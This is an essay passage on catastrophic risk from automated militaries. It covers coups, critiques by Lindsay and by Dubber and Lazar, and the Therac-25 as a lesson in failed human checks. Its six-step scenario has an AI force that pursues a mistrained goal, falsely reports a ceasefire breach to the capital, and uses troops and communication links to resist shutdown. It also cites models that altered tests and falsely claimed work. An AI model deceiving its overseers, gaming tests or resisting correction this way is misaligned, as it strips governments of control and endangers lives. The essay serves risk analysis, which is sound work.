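Reports of China's wider plans suggest that its leaders have little interest in letting a machine replace them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. According to the article, leaders everywhere are too confident in their own judgement to give up such decisions, and Beijing wants machines that follow its orders. It therefore argues that the danger comes from people, because AI may lead them into an arms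 race, mislead them about an enemy's strength, or leave them too little time to think.

That argument is persuasive about nuclear launches but much less reassuring about an automated conventional force. A leader who wants to keep every decision for himself may see his officers' independence as a problem for AI to solve. He could refuse to hand any of his own decisions to AI and still use it to replace every subordinate who might refuse an order.

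### Is war too disorderly for AI?

Some people doubt that anybody could build such a force. Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI succeeds because business provides plenty of data, many chances to practise, and shared rules. War provides poor information and few chances to practise, and nobody enforces its rules. He cites Parnas's objections to missile-defence software to show that the problem is old.

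Lindsay also disputes that machines simply replace people. Cars replaced horses only after people had built roads, garages and petrol stations, and computers created large new industries for the people who program and repair them. He similarly expects armies to need more staff and procedures to support military AI, and to use it mostly where conditions are orderly. He worries more about unmanageable bureaucracy and long, inconclusive conflicts than about robot generals.

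Progress in AI has weakened Lindsay's view of its abilities but not his view of war. He wrote that war at machine speed is always ten years away. Nichols reports that in 2023 AI models succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human expert four minutes, and that by 2026 they did so at tasks that take more than 16 hours. The progress is uneven, however. One model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task. Lindsay would expect such surprises to matter in battle.

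The harder problem for Lindsay's argument is that a coup happens at home. The plotter in the earlier example has accurate maps of the capital, lists of the people he wants to arrest, and roads without minefields. If AI works best in orderly settings, it may be better at seizing its own country's parliament than at defeating a foreign army. As Lindsay argues, many people would probably still work in an automated military, but the technicians who keep the software running may never see its orders, so their presence would not restore the independent judgement that Torges thinks automation removes.

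### Weapons and the danger of capable AI

Some people who already fear advanced AI raise a different objection. They argue that a combat robot cannot repair or copy itself, so a faulty one would kill some people and then stop. An AI able to threaten all of humanity would need much wider skills, such as building its own factories, and an AI with those skills could also get hold of guns. On this view, giving AI weapons removes one small obstacle. Software in control of nuclear weapons would still be extremely dangerous, but for the ordinary reason that software is unreliable.

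The argument is strong for a single robot and for an AI of almost unlimited ability, but weaker for the systems in between. An AI without an army would have to steal passwords, deceive or pay people, and acquire weapons, and somebody might catch it at any step. An AI already in command would have the codes, the fuel schedules and a staff used to following its instructions, so it could do great harm with much less ability than it would need to gain an army. Armed forces guard their systems more closely than most companies do, which reduces the difference, but this helps little if the AI also commands the guards.

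*The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) argues more fully that ordinary unreliability is a danger. It accepts that AI is unusual in giving unpredictable answers, but argues that AI is still software and can act only through a larger system of people, procedures and machines, which fails in ways engineers understand. Its example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that often stopped with obscure error messages. Operators learned to press a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. Hidden software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal.

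The Therac-25 shows well why human approval can fail, but it is a poor guide to an army with AI at every level. Military Times is right that today's AI acts through people and other machines, but in Torges's extreme case, AI would do those people's jobs too. An earlier Therac model had physical locks that blocked dangerous doses even when the software went wrong, whereas the Therac-25 relied on its software instead. Soldiers who can refuse an order are a similar barrier outside the software, and automating their jobs would remove it.

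### The demand for a mechanism

Sceptics also ask how a misaligned system would turn a wrong goal into mass killing. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar expect a catastrophic risk from military AI, but they raise the same complaint in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They find that most accounts in writing on AI safety show only that a disaster is conceivable, which gives a government little idea of what to prevent.

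For an automated army, a mechanism might look like this:

1. **Training produces a wrong goal.** A system learns to keep enemy forces away from the border. In every exercise this is also what its orders require, so nobody can tell the two apart.
2. **The system passes its trials.** No trial includes an order to withdraw while the enemy is still nearby.
3. **War extends its authority.** The government loses officers and lets the system run most brigades, the supply depots and the communications between them.
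4. **Orders and goal come into conflict.** The government agrees to a ceasefire and orders a withdrawal.
5. **The system misreports.** It delays the withdrawal and tells the capital that the enemy has broken the ceasefire.
6. **The system resists correction.** Officials discover the deception and try to shut it down. By then it controls their links to the brigades and uses troops to protect its computers.

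The evidence is uneven across these steps. The coin experiment is a small version of the first two. The third is a political choice that governments could decline to make. The fifth has minor precedents. CNAS reports that models in 2025 sometimes falsely claimed to have done things, and altered tests to make failed programming work look successful. The last step goes furthest beyond the evidence, because no experiment has shown an AI system holding out against a state. The sequence could become catastrophic even without that step. If the neighbour had nuclear weapons, a false report of a broken ceasefire might restart the war and lead to escalation.

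Dubber and Lazar offer a good reason to doubt the last step. Physical weapons need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a rogue machine can do only limited damage before its supplies run out. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. They are more worried about AI agents built for cyberwar, which can copy themselves without supplies.

This limit applies to a whole army only if someone other than the AI controls its supplies. If the brigades carry fuel for three days and people run the depots, officials can close the depots and wait for the fuel to run out. If the same AI system runs the depots, the trucks and the loading equipment, officials would have to destroy part of their own supply network to stop it. A government that automated its brigades could therefore keep the depots under people who take orders through a separate channel. Those people would also need to recognize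 false orders, because a system short of fuel might send them one.
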